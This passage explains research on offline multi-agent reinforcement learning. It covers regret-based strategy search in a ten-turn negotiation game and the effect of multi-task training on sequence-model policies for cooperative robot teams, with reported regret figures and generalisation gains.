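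In a negotiation, maximin may give no guidance. Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, study a game in which two players divide a pool of items they value differently. If they don't agree within ten turns, both get nothing. The worst possible partner refuses every reasonable offer and makes none, so every strategy has a worst case of zero. Planning for such a partner ignores the fact that a real one also wants a deal.

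Nguyen and Wellman therefore look for strategies with low *regret*, the amount a player could gain by switching to the best response. Their method trains several models of the game on the recorded data and penalises a strategy where the models disagree, which guards against missing data rather than a hostile partner. With 1,000 randomly played games, a moderate penalty gave an average regret of 2.12, compared with 3.68 for an earlier method without it. In tuning runs, raising the penalty weight from 4 to 6 increased the regret from 2.12 to 3.75, because the larger penalty kept the search away from valuable strategies.

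They also found that imitating strong players can be a mistake. Given 2,000 games between players who followed five different equilibrium strategies, their method had a regret of 0.64, compared with about 1.8 for an earlier method that mixes its solution with a clone of the recorded behaviour. Each recorded strategy was a good response to a player following the same equilibrium, but a mixture of these strategies may not be a good response to any strategy.

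In a fully cooperative team, one system can control every agent, so maximising over the other agents' actions is correct. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) trains sequence models for such teams, for example robots that share a warehouse. The model chooses the agents' actions one at a time, each given the actions already chosen, to maximise the expected shared reward. An agent can count on its teammates' cooperation because the same policy selects their actions.

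The main difficulty in these experiments was unfamiliar tasks rather than hostile or unlucky outcomes. Training on several tasks instead of one raised performance on unseen tasks by a factor of 3.2 on average, while adding more data from the same tasks helped much less. The tests always used teams trained together. If one warehouse robot came from another manufacturer, the model would no longer choose that robot's actions, and a plan that relied on the robot's help could fail in the same way as a plan that relies on luck.
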